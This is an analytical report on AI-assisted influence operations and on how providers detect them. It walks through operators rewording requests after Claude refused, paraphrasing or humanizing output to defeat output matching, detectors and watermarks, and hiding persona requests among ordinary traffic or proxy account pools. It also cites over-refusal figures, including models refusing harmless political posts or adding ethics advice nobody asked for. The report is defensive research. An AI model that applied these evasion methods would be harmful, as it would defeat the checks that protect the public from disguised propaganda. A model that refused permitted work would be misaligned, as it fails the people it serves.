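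Some of the retail work was deceptive too. In one job, the operator turned a promotional announcement into tweets that looked like ordinary people's, with a link in every fifth one. A classifier that accepted this template because marketers use it would also accept the political posts. Rejecting the template would stop some undisclosed advertising, which may be acceptable, but it would also inconvenience agencies writing openly for a brand's own account. The instruction to make the posts look like spontaneous public comment instead of a coordinated campaign revealed the political work.

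### Research and counter-disinformation

People who study influence operations sometimes have to imitate them. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole campaigns, and its software prompts a language model for a core message, emotional hooks, keywords and post templates. The posts go to simulated users on a simulated platform. InfoOps Bench selects 50 new claims every week and presents each in four framings, so each model tested receives about 200 requests a week to promote state propaganda. A provider that saw only those requests could hardly distinguish the researchers from propagandists.

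The Malaysian case, GTG-84005, was similarly ambiguous. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that sold the platform, presented it as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. A real tool of that kind might well need lists of suspicious accounts, examples of false stories and data on which voters are targeted. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, and the defensive description would have been useful in that bid too.

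The platform's functions did not fit the cover story. It profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty, and managed the fake X accounts. Customers could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Somebody defending an election has no reason to order artificial views. The company's documentation advertised a "military-grade" system for "political operations".

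Operators can also pose as researchers to deceive readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Such a front lends authority to published articles, and its operators may not have needed to give the model a cover story.

### Rewording a refused request

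Cover stories often appear only after a refusal. Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's fabricated dossiers as material for political defamation and objected to language that evoked a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

In the Central African operation, GTG-04001, Claude drafted contracts for staff of the radio station Lengo Songo that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also recommended whom to keep or dismiss based on their article scores. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label but kept the scoring, so an employee with the wrong politics would still have lost the same points.

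The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. It isn't clear whether the later version still named anyone, so the refusal may have protected these people or may have changed only the attribution.

No single rewording works on every model. In Kanke's experiment, describing the desired effect without naming the dishonest technique lowered GPT-5.5's refusals from 33% to 2% but raised Claude's from 38% to 68%. The prompt versions also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

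An operator who rewords a request leaves the earlier version in the account's history. A scoring sheet with neutral headings could belong to any radio station when read alone, but it is plainly a political test when read with the earlier version. Account-level monitoring can compare the two, unless the operator makes the second attempt from another account or with another company's model.

A reworded request is weak evidence of an influence operation by itself, because honest customers reword requests too. A hate-speech researcher whose direct requests fail almost every time has to reword them or give up. The more often a provider refuses innocent requests, the more common innocent rewording becomes, and the less rewording helps distinguish operators from honest customers.

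### Details the story does not need

A provider can test a cover story by considering what the stated purpose would require and looking for anything left over. A novel about a troll farm needs a few convincing posts, but it doesn't need 50 that fit a platform's character limit and are ready to copy. The most useful details differ in how well they fit honest work:

| Detail in the request | Fiction | Marketing | Research |
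|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags in current use | Rarely needed | Normal | Useful for realistic tests |
| A real person as the target | Common in satire | Normal in election campaigns | Sometimes needed |
| A posting schedule for many accounts | Hardly ever needed | Normal for a client's own accounts | Needed only inside a simulation |
| Instructions to hide coordination | Possible as part of the plot | Hard to justify | Possible when making test data |

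None of these details rules out every innocent purpose. Instructions to hide coordination are probably the most telling, particularly in marketing, since many countries require advertisers to disclose paid endorsements. A combination of details is stronger evidence than any one alone. A researcher might need realistic hashtags and a novelist might mock a real minister, but few people writing a novel would want both, along with a timetable for next week. Ordinary roleplay also doesn't require contact with the character's real acquaintances. In the network aligned with an Iranian opposition group, participants had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, told it that it was now him and used it to talk to his contacts.

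This test is based on a handful of exposed operations and has no measured error rate. Operators can also leave incriminating details out of the request and add them later. For a small batch, the extra work is modest, because operators can easily add hashtags themselves and keep the schedule in other software. Leaving out the details would be harder for an operator who wants the model to respond to live events in the voices of a hundred personas, because those replies have to mention real people and current disputes.

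Many operators make little effort to hide such details. The Bangladeshi operator's program was named "fake_news_3.py". In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator's standing instructions openly described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. Providers should therefore look for obvious signs first.

A classifier could avoid being misled by false purposes if it read only the model's answer, since fifty posts attacking a real politician look the same whatever purpose the customer gave. But it would also ignore honest purposes, so it would treat a satirist the same as an influence operator.

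### Refusing, asking or allowing

Strict rules burden the people whose honest work most resembles an influence operation. Quelle and colleagues measured part of this burden by asking models for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 70% of these requests and 9% of requests for propaganda, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 95% and 44%, respectively. Haiku was much harder to misuse, but also more frustrating for people writing ordinary political posts. In some of its failures, it wrote the post but added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as watering down the claim.

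Personas can also cause false refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models given personas wrongly refused an average of 14.68% of requests in a task about offensiveness, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 87%. The average was only 1.37% on a test of logical inference. Anthropic reports far lower rates for Opus 5, which refused 0.09% of sensitive but harmless prompts through the API and 0.47% in Anthropic's own app. These findings are compatible because Anthropic's prompts covered 16 policy areas, and the average can be low even if a few people are refused often, such as a novelist writing about a troll farm who may send difficult requests all day.

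A refusal stops the text immediately, but when the evidence is weak, most of the people refused are innocent. Refusing makes more sense when a request combines mass production with deception, as the large-scale personas in GTG-14010 seem to have done. The model should also keep its explanation of the refusal short. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes explained its refusals to help with coordinated fake posting in so much detail that a user could have learned what platforms look for.

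A gentler response is to ask for context. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier than its predecessors, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work. An honest customer can answer in a few seconds. An operator can lie, but the lie limits what they can plausibly ask for next. Someone who claims to be writing a novel and later asks for a posting schedule has contradicted that story, though the contradiction can be noticed only if both requests come from the same account.

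A model can also give part of what the user wants, such as three sample characters instead of a hundred ready-made profiles. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested nine models on questions with no stated motive, a benign one or a malicious one, and found that they gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. This seems a missed opportunity for persona requests, because a few characters are enough for many novelists but of little use to a large network.

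The remaining option is to allow the request and review the activity later. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) shows why some later review is necessary. On 600 single prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the rates fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

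Reviewing conversations afterward works better for small persona requests than for questions about weapons, because one fake comment does little harm and the provider can wait for more evidence. However, some propaganda gets through in the meantime, and the provider has to store conversations. Reviewers also need to find out where the text ended up. If the customer said it was for a novel and it appears under six names on X, reviewers can see that the cover story was false, but an operator can make that match harder to find by changing the text before posting it.

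## Rewriting the text before it is published

Output matching is easy when an operator posts a model's answer unchanged, and gets harder with every edit. Deleting a dash can defeat the simplest comparison. A full paraphrase can make the same claim about the same people with almost none of the original wording.

### Three ways to compare a post with a stored answer

A provider usually starts with answers from an account it already suspects and looks for them in public posts. The simplest method is to search for the exact text. The provider can allow for small changes by ignoring capitalization, spacing and punctuation, and by removing invisible characters. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, inserted such characters into documents and found that cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly.

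An exact match between a long sentence in a public post and a model's answer is strong evidence that the post came from the model. A match on a phrase like "Great point!" is weak evidence, because thousands of people post it every day. The provider also has to check that the model's answer predates the post, since a customer may have pasted a stranger's public post into the model to translate it.

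A more tolerant method compares short runs of words. Software lists every pair of neighbouring words in each text and calculates:

overlap = pairs found in both texts / pairs found in either text

The third method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning. Suppose a model writes, "The bakery on Mill Street sold out of bread before nine this morning." Three posts then appear online:

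| Post | Word pairs shared with the original | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery on Mill Street ran out of bread before nine this morning. | 10 | 71% |
| By nine today, the Mill Street baker had no loaves left. | 1 | 5% |
| No bread left at the Mill Street bakery by nine again. | 1 | 5% |

Changing one word leaves most of the word pairs intact. The paraphrase about the baker keeps only "Mill Street", but its embedding would still be close to the original's because it reports the same event. The embedding of the post that ends in "again" would probably be just as close, even though that post comes from a disappointed customer who never saw the original.

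Shill and Nandi measured the same effect on whole documents. Paraphrasing reduced similarity in three-letter sequences to 0.50, while similarity in meaning stayed at 0.87 (1 means identical).

Researchers can combine measures of meaning and wording. *Unmasking information manipulation* (2023) treats two messages with similar meanings as copies if changing at most 31% of the characters would turn one into the other. It counts the pair as a rewording if more changes are needed, and as a translation if the languages differ. The better of its two measures of meaning achieved 99.2% precision and recall, but on messages the researchers had constructed for the test, which are cleaner than real posts.

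### Why short posts produce false matches

A short post contains few details, so unconnected people often write posts that mean the same thing. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of how stories spread from unreliable news websites, used embeddings to find passages that shared a narrative. This is a good way to follow a rumour, but passages that share a narrative may have different authors.

The problem also appeared in *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of Indian accounts on X that repeat misinformation. Some clustering methods grouped tweets by meaning and included many that were not duplicates, so the researchers required nearly identical text. They found 514,958 duplicate tweets from 4,938 accounts, and all 200 clusters they checked by hand contained only duplicates. However, this stricter requirement would have missed a competent paraphrase. Comparing word sequences doesn't entirely prevent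 false matches either. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a dataset for training language models, reports that short documents produced more false duplicates than long ones.

Matching posts by meaning is better for checking accounts a provider already suspects than for finding new ones, because a wider search produces more false matches. Suppose a provider compares seven generated tweets with a million public posts on the same subject, and one unconnected pair in 100,000 is as similar as a tweet and its paraphrase. The seven million comparisons would produce about 70 false matches and at most seven correct ones. Comparing the tweets with 20 posts from each of seven suspected accounts would take 980 comparisons and produce about 0.01 false matches. The error rate would be higher among accounts that promote the same cause, but the method would still work better on suspected accounts than in a wide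 search.

The provider also has to obtain the posts to compare them with its model's answers. An investigator can paste a sentence into a search engine, but finding every post with a similar meaning requires bulk access to the platform's data. Neither the provider nor the platform can easily run the full comparison alone, because each has only part of the data.

### Fish Food, where exact matching worked

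In the Rybar-linked operation that OpenAI named Fish Food, the main user wrote in Russian and requested batches of comments in English. OpenAI found exact copies of many of these comments on X and Telegram, posted by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Six of seven tweets from one prompt appeared on six different X accounts. Four texts from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts, two of which quoted the other two, so one user's output looked like people responding to each other.

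The matches established that the texts had a common source, but not who controlled the accounts. OpenAI could not determine how the texts reached the accounts, some of which seem to have posted material that its models had not written. One person may have run them all, or a supplier may have delivered comments to several clients. Somebody may have reworded the missing seventh tweet, deleted it or never posted it, and a search for exact text can't distinguish between these possibilities.

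The most popular of the six tweets had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text. If operators see the same pattern, they have little reason to rewrite text just to attract readers.

Text can also change without an attempt to disguise it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes exact matches between Claude's output and posts by two channels of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Other headlines from the same work appeared with slight variations at RIA Novosti, another state agency. Editors routinely change headlines, so these variations aren't evidence that anyone was trying to evade output matching.

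### Punctuation, tone and nationality

The best-documented disguise is the removal of em dashes, which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. In October 2025 OpenAI described a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave them out, or apparently deleted them by hand. The dashes also disappeared from published articles in Trolling Stone and No Bell, and deleting them garbled one text. These edits were probably meant for human readers. They barely affect output matching, because software can ignore punctuation.

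OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes another operation, which left the em dashes in its generated text. Its accounts, probably Chinese, generated posts about the South China Sea, where China claims most of the water inside a boundary known as the nine-dash line. OpenAI found the text on X and TikTok. Deleting the dashes would not have hidden the operation, because its accounts used stock photos and default usernames, and often only other accounts in the network replied to their posts. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found some of the accounts.

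Operators also ask for text that sounds human. In the Central African operation, the operator told Claude to avoid formatting habits that made the news read like AI output. The Kenyan operator had Claude "humanize" batches of 50 topics and tweets that were already drafted. According to Anthropic, the operator mainly needed volume and an appearance of authenticity.

OpenAI found that the operators of accounts promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They wrote their instructions in Russian and requested mostly English comments, which promoted the institute's articles on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Readers saw only the English comments, but OpenAI could also see the Russian instructions, so the request to hide the operators' nationality became evidence against them.

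The operators also disguised only part of the operation. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, one of which called a former German government the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after the colours of its three parties. OpenAI inferred that the article was a machine translation from a Slavic language. A related Telegram channel, which posed as American, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

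Copied and misattributed articles were a worse problem for the website than its English, and rewriting the social media comments could not fix them. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One attributed research on migration to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale because its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers but its posts drew few views.

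### Whether operators paraphrase with a second model

The published influence cases contain no confirmed example of an operator writing persona posts with one model and paraphrasing them with another. The Kenyan case comes closest, because Claude rewrote existing drafts, but Anthropic does not say whether a person or another model had written them. The Malaysian platform had Claude rewrite news several times, and CopyCop rewrites articles with its own model. Both started with other outlets' reporting, so the rewriting disguised plagiarism rather than text a model had already generated.

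It is still reasonable to infer that some operators do this. Many already use several models, paraphrasing costs very little, and companies openly sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. The first provider would also struggle to document the tactic. If a search for the original wording finds nothing, the operator may have paraphrased the text or never used it.

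### What paraphrase does to AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector doesn't need stored answers to estimate whether a model wrote a text, so social media companies and outside researchers can use one too. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) showed that paraphrasing software could defeat the detectors of the time, but more recent results are mixed.

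Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors with the paraphraser from the 2023 study. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of unedited human documents, then also paraphrased human documents to see what would happen to innocent writers. Four of the nine show the range of results:

| Detector | AI texts caught before paraphrase | AI texts caught after paraphrase | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
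|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (one version) | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 3% |

All nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing, but five of them, including Binoculars, became better at ranking AI texts above unedited human ones. Paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more uniform, which improved the ranking overall but moved some texts below the strict threshold. The paraphraser also left its own signature on everything it rewrote, which explains why some detectors began to flag paraphrased human texts as AI. A post that someone writes and then asks a model to polish might also be flagged.

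Persona posts are even harder to detect because they are short. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate for AI texts fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR seemed to improve only because it now flagged 61% of the human texts as well. The documents were in English and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may differ for current models.

In other tests too, the effect depended on the rewriting and the detector. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model never made ChatGPT's answers harder to distinguish from human text, and usually made them easier to distinguish. Heavier rewriting moved the answers towards the range where the detectors were uncertain. By contrast, *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained detectors by 12 to 13 percentage points.

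Commercial humanizers vary just as widely. *Humanized but Still True* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined the output of 11 of them. Seven commercial detectors put the average probability that a text was human at 0.13 for one tool's output and 0.96 for another's. In a separate test, the researchers used an openly available humanizer to rewrite AI drafts of American government texts. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the human originals, four detectors caught only 5% to 20% of the rewritten texts. A general-purpose model, prompted only to identify who had produced each text, caught 57%. The researchers set these thresholds on the same texts they used for testing, so a detector in daily use would probably do worse.

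Even a perfect detector would reveal only that a model had written a post, and many honest people publish posts written by models. Detection is more useful when an investigator has a group of accounts to examine. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) reports that ordinary paraphrase leaves stylistic traces and that detection improves as more documents become available.

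### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text as a model generates it. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to favour some next words slightly over others. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's SynthID as the first text watermark in a working product and notes that providers still have no common standard.

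A paraphrase replaces many of the words that carry the watermark. In *SAMark* (2026), detection of SynthID text fell from 99% to between 25% and 44%, depending on how the researchers rewrote it. For the paper's own scheme, which is designed to survive paraphrase, detection was still 77% to 84%. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrase removed the watermark from 58 of 59 texts where it had been detectable. That test used an open-source version of SynthID that detected only 20% of marked texts before any paraphrasing, so it is weak evidence about Google's own service.

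*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) and other early surveys could only speculate about some of these defences, but some watermarks now survive a paraphrase fairly well. They would still be of limited use against persona networks. A 20-word comment has few word choices in which to detect a watermark, and an operator may use a model that doesn't add one. People can also forge some watermarks in human text, so finding one does not prove that a model wrote it.

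### Searching the stored answers

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on the provider's records instead of a hidden mark. The provider stores every answer, and software searches the collection for the closest match to a suspicious text. In their tests on a collection of up to 15 million texts, this search detected paraphrases better than the other methods did. Only the provider can run the search, because nobody else has the stored answers.

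The 2023 survey cites a finding that five successive rounds of paraphrasing reduced the search's accuracy by 75%. Each round can also move the text further from the message the operator intended. The search also depends on stored answers, which zero-retention contracts prohibit.

Newer evidence on the search is mostly indirect. In *WoE Wrote It* (2026), researchers had one model paraphrase text written by another. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. This suggests that a provider could tell a paraphrase of a stored answer from an independent answer to the same question. The gap may be smaller for a batch of short comments that all make the same point.

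Translation also makes coordination harder to detect. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram discussions during crises, will test how much coordination researchers can recover by comparing meanings across languages. The paper treats this as an open question and points out that language models remove the copied wording that most older methods of finding coordinated accounts relied on.

### What rewriting leaves in place

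Rewriting a post after the model has generated it does not change the request that produced it. As long as the provider stores the request data, it still has the instructions, the batch size and whatever the operator revealed about the purpose. It can also act without finding any of the posts, as Anthropic did against the S2T surveillance platform. However, the provider loses proof that a customer published the text deceptively, and that proof matters most when the request looked innocent.

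A post that makes a particular claim usually still makes it after rewriting. Wang and colleagues found that 77% to 96% of numbers and 65% to 100% of names survived the 11 humanizers, depending on the tool. An invented statistic that appears in a model's answer and then in posts by six apparent strangers is therefore a useful clue, especially if nobody had published it before. The clue is weaker once the statistic has spread, because innocent people will repeat it too.

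In the same study, every rewriting tool altered at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quotations, many of which were sample phrases and not anyone's actual words, so changing them did not always make the text false. An operator who needs 50 posts to give the same figure or quote the same minister would still have to check each one, or the personas might contradict each other.

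Links are even harder to disguise when a post is meant to send readers somewhere. In Fish Food, the main user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have connected to Rybar, and asked for comments about it. Three of the comments appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article. Rewording them would have hidden their shared wording, but the channels would still have been promoting the same obscure article. The Burke Institute's accounts had the same weakness, since some did little besides post its articles.

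Posting times can also reveal coordination after the text has been reworded. In September 2025, websites run by the French advertising agency published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency had adapted the tone for different regions, but Anthropic still recognised the coordination. Honest newspapers can publish the same news agency report at almost the same time, but the timing was stronger evidence here because the sites claimed to be independent and used the same hosting.

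Rewriting may even make a persona network more uniform, which would be a problem for an operator who wants a hundred distinct voices. If one paraphraser processes all the text, the personas of a retired teacher and a teenage gamer may end up with the same habits of phrasing. This is an inference from the signatures that Shill and Nandi found, and nobody has tested it on a real network.

An operator who sends the drafts to a second provider for rewriting gives that company both the finished posts and the instructions for disguising them. From the Kenyan operator's requests, Anthropic could see a batch of political tweets and the aim of making them look spontaneous. Many first requests for a persona reveal less than that. The second provider still has to notice the drafts among the essays, job applications and emails that people ask it to rewrite every day. An operator who rewrites the drafts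 with a local model doesn't expose them to a second provider at all.

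## Hiding persona requests among ordinary work

An operator's persona requests are harder to notice when the same account also sends ordinary requests. This mixed traffic has three main sources. A marketing firm may serve honest clients alongside an influence operation, an operator may use one account for both propaganda and office work, and a proxy service passes many unrelated customers' requests to a provider through accounts it controls.

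Only some of this mixing is deliberate camouflage. Anthropic has described a proxy service that mixed traffic to avoid detection, but the published influence cases contain no clear example of an operator sending requests it didn't need in order to avoid detection. The network of conservative X accounts probably replied to posts about sport to hide from X and its users, not from an AI provider.

### Firms with honest clients

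Anthropic says that in two of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work. It does not identify the two firms. One may be behind the Kenyan case, which included retail work. Another likely candidate is LKM Company, the French digital advertising agency that ran GTG-54002. Anthropic's description of GTG-54002 doesn't mention any legitimate client work, so it is unknown how much of that work passed through the same account.

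LKM used Claude to write for about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms. Each had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the content. The agency registered the websites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and signed the articles with invented journalists' names. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mainly for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. LKM gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

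The requests resembled honest content marketing. Each was for a web-ready article of a set length, with three or four links to other pages on the site to help it rank higher in search results. A hotel chain's agency might order travel articles to the same specification. The changing political slant also made it hard to tell who was paying.

The coverage of Congo was the best clue to a customer. It usually supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic thinks this slant may reflect the interests of one or more customers with a stake in the conflict, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that a government directed the work. Only 318 of the 8,913 articles (3.6%) were about Congo. The rest may have served other clients or made the websites look like real newspapers. A fact-checker in Kinshasa, quoted in Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes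 AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026), said his team had not recognised the operation's full extent before Anthropic revealed it.

Commercial work can also expose an operation. OpenAI found that a minority of the text generated by accounts connected to Comm&Sense, the Philippine marketing company, was ordinary marketing material, which suggested a firm with several clients. The accounts also generated sales pitches for the influence operation, claiming that it had created five TikTok channels to promote President Marcos's agenda. The operation's political comments were typically no more than ten words long, so the pitches were much stronger evidence.

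The main user in Fish Food, the operation linked to Rybar, left similar evidence. OpenAI found that this user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including a network of accounts to amplify their messages, and edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Operators who sell influence have to describe it to customers, and they risk exposure when they use a monitored model to do so.

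### Office work on the same account

Many operators seem to use models for ordinary office work. In the data-centre campaign, OpenAI saw users ask ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. Those tasks would look harmless in most accounts. The same users also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. Those requests are more suspicious, though social media agencies need similar tools.

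In the China-linked campaign about technology and tariffs, the users' other requests helped OpenAI identify them. They used terms typical of China's public security system when asking for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai. The No Bell user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions, which were in Russian. Some members of a Cambodian romance scam, which was not an influence operation, were even less careful and gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

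These operators probably mixed tasks for convenience, since someone seeking camouflage would choose work that revealed nothing about their employer. Other cases are ambiguous. Some Russian-language accounts in Trolling Stone also generated promotional material for women's groups, some of it about yoga and meditation. Press reports have linked such activities to recruitment for Rudnev's alleged cult, but OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were.

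Office work probably exposes operators less often than published cases suggest, because an operator whose other requests were all for recipes and holiday plans would be harder to catch, and so less likely to appear in those cases.

### How dilution affects a detector

Suppose an operator sends 200 suspicious requests and 50 ordinary ones from the same account:

200 / 250 = 80%

If the account sends 3,800 ordinary requests instead, the suspicious share falls:

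200 / 4,000 = 5%

Adding ordinary work reduces the share of requests that are suspicious, but not their number or the amount of propaganda the operator gets. Halving the share requires doubling total traffic, so an operator with 200 suspicious requests would need 20,000 requests in total to reduce it to 1%. A busy agency or a proxy service may have that much traffic anyway. An operator working alone would have to script and pay for thousands of filler requests, which might themselves look odd.

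Ordinary requests most easily dilute a suspicion score that is averaged across an account. If suspicious requests score 0.9 and ordinary ones score 0.1, the average is 0.74 in the smaller account and 0.14 in the larger one, compared with 0.1 in an account with only ordinary requests.

Counting suspicious requests avoids this problem, because ordinary requests don't lower the count. But large customers accumulate more false positives. The table shows the expected results for a detector that catches 90% of suspicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of most customers' ordinary requests. The assumed false-positive rate is 5% for an honest marketing agency, because its work looks more like an influence operation's.

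| Account | Requests | Expected flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with little other work | 250 | 181 | 72% |
| Operator with a lot of other work | 4,000 | 218 | 5% |
| Ordinary customer | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Large ordinary customer | 25,000 | 250 | 1% |
| Honest marketing agency | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |

If the provider investigated every account with more than 150 flags, it would catch the operator in both cases. But it would also investigate the large ordinary customer simply because it is large, and the honest agency because of the kind of work it does.

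A provider can correct for size by comparing an account's flags with the number it would expect from an innocent account of that size. The busy operator's 218 flags stand out against an expected 40, but the comparison works only if the provider knows the normal false-positive rate for that type of customer. If 5% were normal for marketing agencies, an operator posing as one would look almost exactly like the honest agency in the table. Small errors in that rate also matter more as accounts grow. If the operator's account sent 18,000 requests, the detector would flag about 358 of them, while an innocent account of the same size with a 2% false-positive rate would get 360 flags.

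Adding ordinary requests is less effective against clustering, in which the provider groups an account's requests by similarity and judges each group separately. The 200 suspicious requests might form their own group, and the provider would judge that group the same way whether the account also made 50 ordinary requests or 3,800. But requests for personas that discuss many subjects may not form one group, and an operator who uses the same template for politics and retail may produce a group that contains both.

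Clustering also causes more false alarms for large customers, because they have more groups. If each innocent group has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a customer with five groups has about a 5% chance of at least one, and a customer with 50 groups has nearly a 40% chance. The provider can require stronger evidence from each group in a large account, but it will then miss more small operations.

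Another option is to examine only an account's most suspicious requests, as Brown and colleagues' defence did. If 5% of an account's 400 requests came from the operation, all 20 could fit among the 30 that the defence kept, provided they looked more suspicious than the account's other work. Summaries of a whole account may be more vulnerable to dilution, because a model summarising a month of an agency's work could reasonably leave out 5% of it.

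### Proxy services and account pools

Proxy services can mix requests from thousands of unrelated users. In China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, people call these services "transfer stations". Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found that their customers include professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists, some of whom pay as little as 10% of the official price. Some resellers divide one subscription among dozens of customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens*. The trade is open enough that an occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in the business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

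The best evidence of deliberate mixing comes from illicit distillation campaigns, which copied models and did not run personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a proxy network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. Such proxy services also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

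According to the September report, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts and relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that looked like home internet. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that correctly links all the accounts in a pool therefore still can't assume that their requests come from one organisation, and combining the evidence from them could implicate the wrong customer.

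Spreading requests across a pool of accounts can also make each account look lightly used. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. If it divided them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about as many as a light user might send.

Anthropic could still find patterns in the combined traffic. Its February disclosure gives an example prompt, similar to ones it had seen, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Such a request looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also identified distillers through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data attached to requests.

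A persona network would produce a much weaker pattern. If an operator's 200 requests had been among the 300,000 that Moonshot relayed, they would have made up less than 0.07% of them, and they might have varied more than a distiller's prompts. The disclosures are good evidence that proxy services mix customers' traffic, but they give little reason to think a provider could find a small influence operation in it.

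It is also unclear how many influence operators use these pools. Anthropic says some operators reached Claude through third-party services that masked their IP addresses, but it has not described an influence operation hidden among a reseller's other customers. The dating-app studio ran personas through Chinese proxy services, but its purpose was fraud.

An operator who uses a proxy to hide from the provider may expose the whole campaign to the reseller, who can read and keep every request. IBTimes UK noted that systematic harvesting and sale of these records was unconfirmed. Anthropic's September report says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude that intermediaries had logged.

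### Who loses access when a shared account is banned

If 40 people share a subscription and one of them is an influence operator, a ban also cuts off the other 39. Those who knowingly bought access from an unauthorised reseller have a weak complaint, because the provider can ban the account for resale without proving that anyone used it for propaganda. Losing access may still hurt a student who cannot buy it legally.

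Some users don't know they are using a proxy. When Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded requests to Claude, their customers had no way to know that a ban by Anthropic could affect them. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and disabling a stolen key can interrupt the victim's software. If a marketing firm is banned, employees who write honest advertisements lose access along with the people who run the operation.

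A ban may not stop the operator, who could move to another pool as Alibaba did. Anthropic tries to trace proxy traffic to a specific organisation and then act against all its accounts. This makes sense for a company that sends millions of requests, but a persona operator who sends 200 may never attract that much attention.

When the account holder is honest, the provider can ask it to remove the suspicious client instead of banning everyone who uses the account. An agency could do this easily if it kept each client's work separate. If the agency were running the operation itself, the request would not help and would reveal which work the provider had noticed.

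### Making resellers identify their customers

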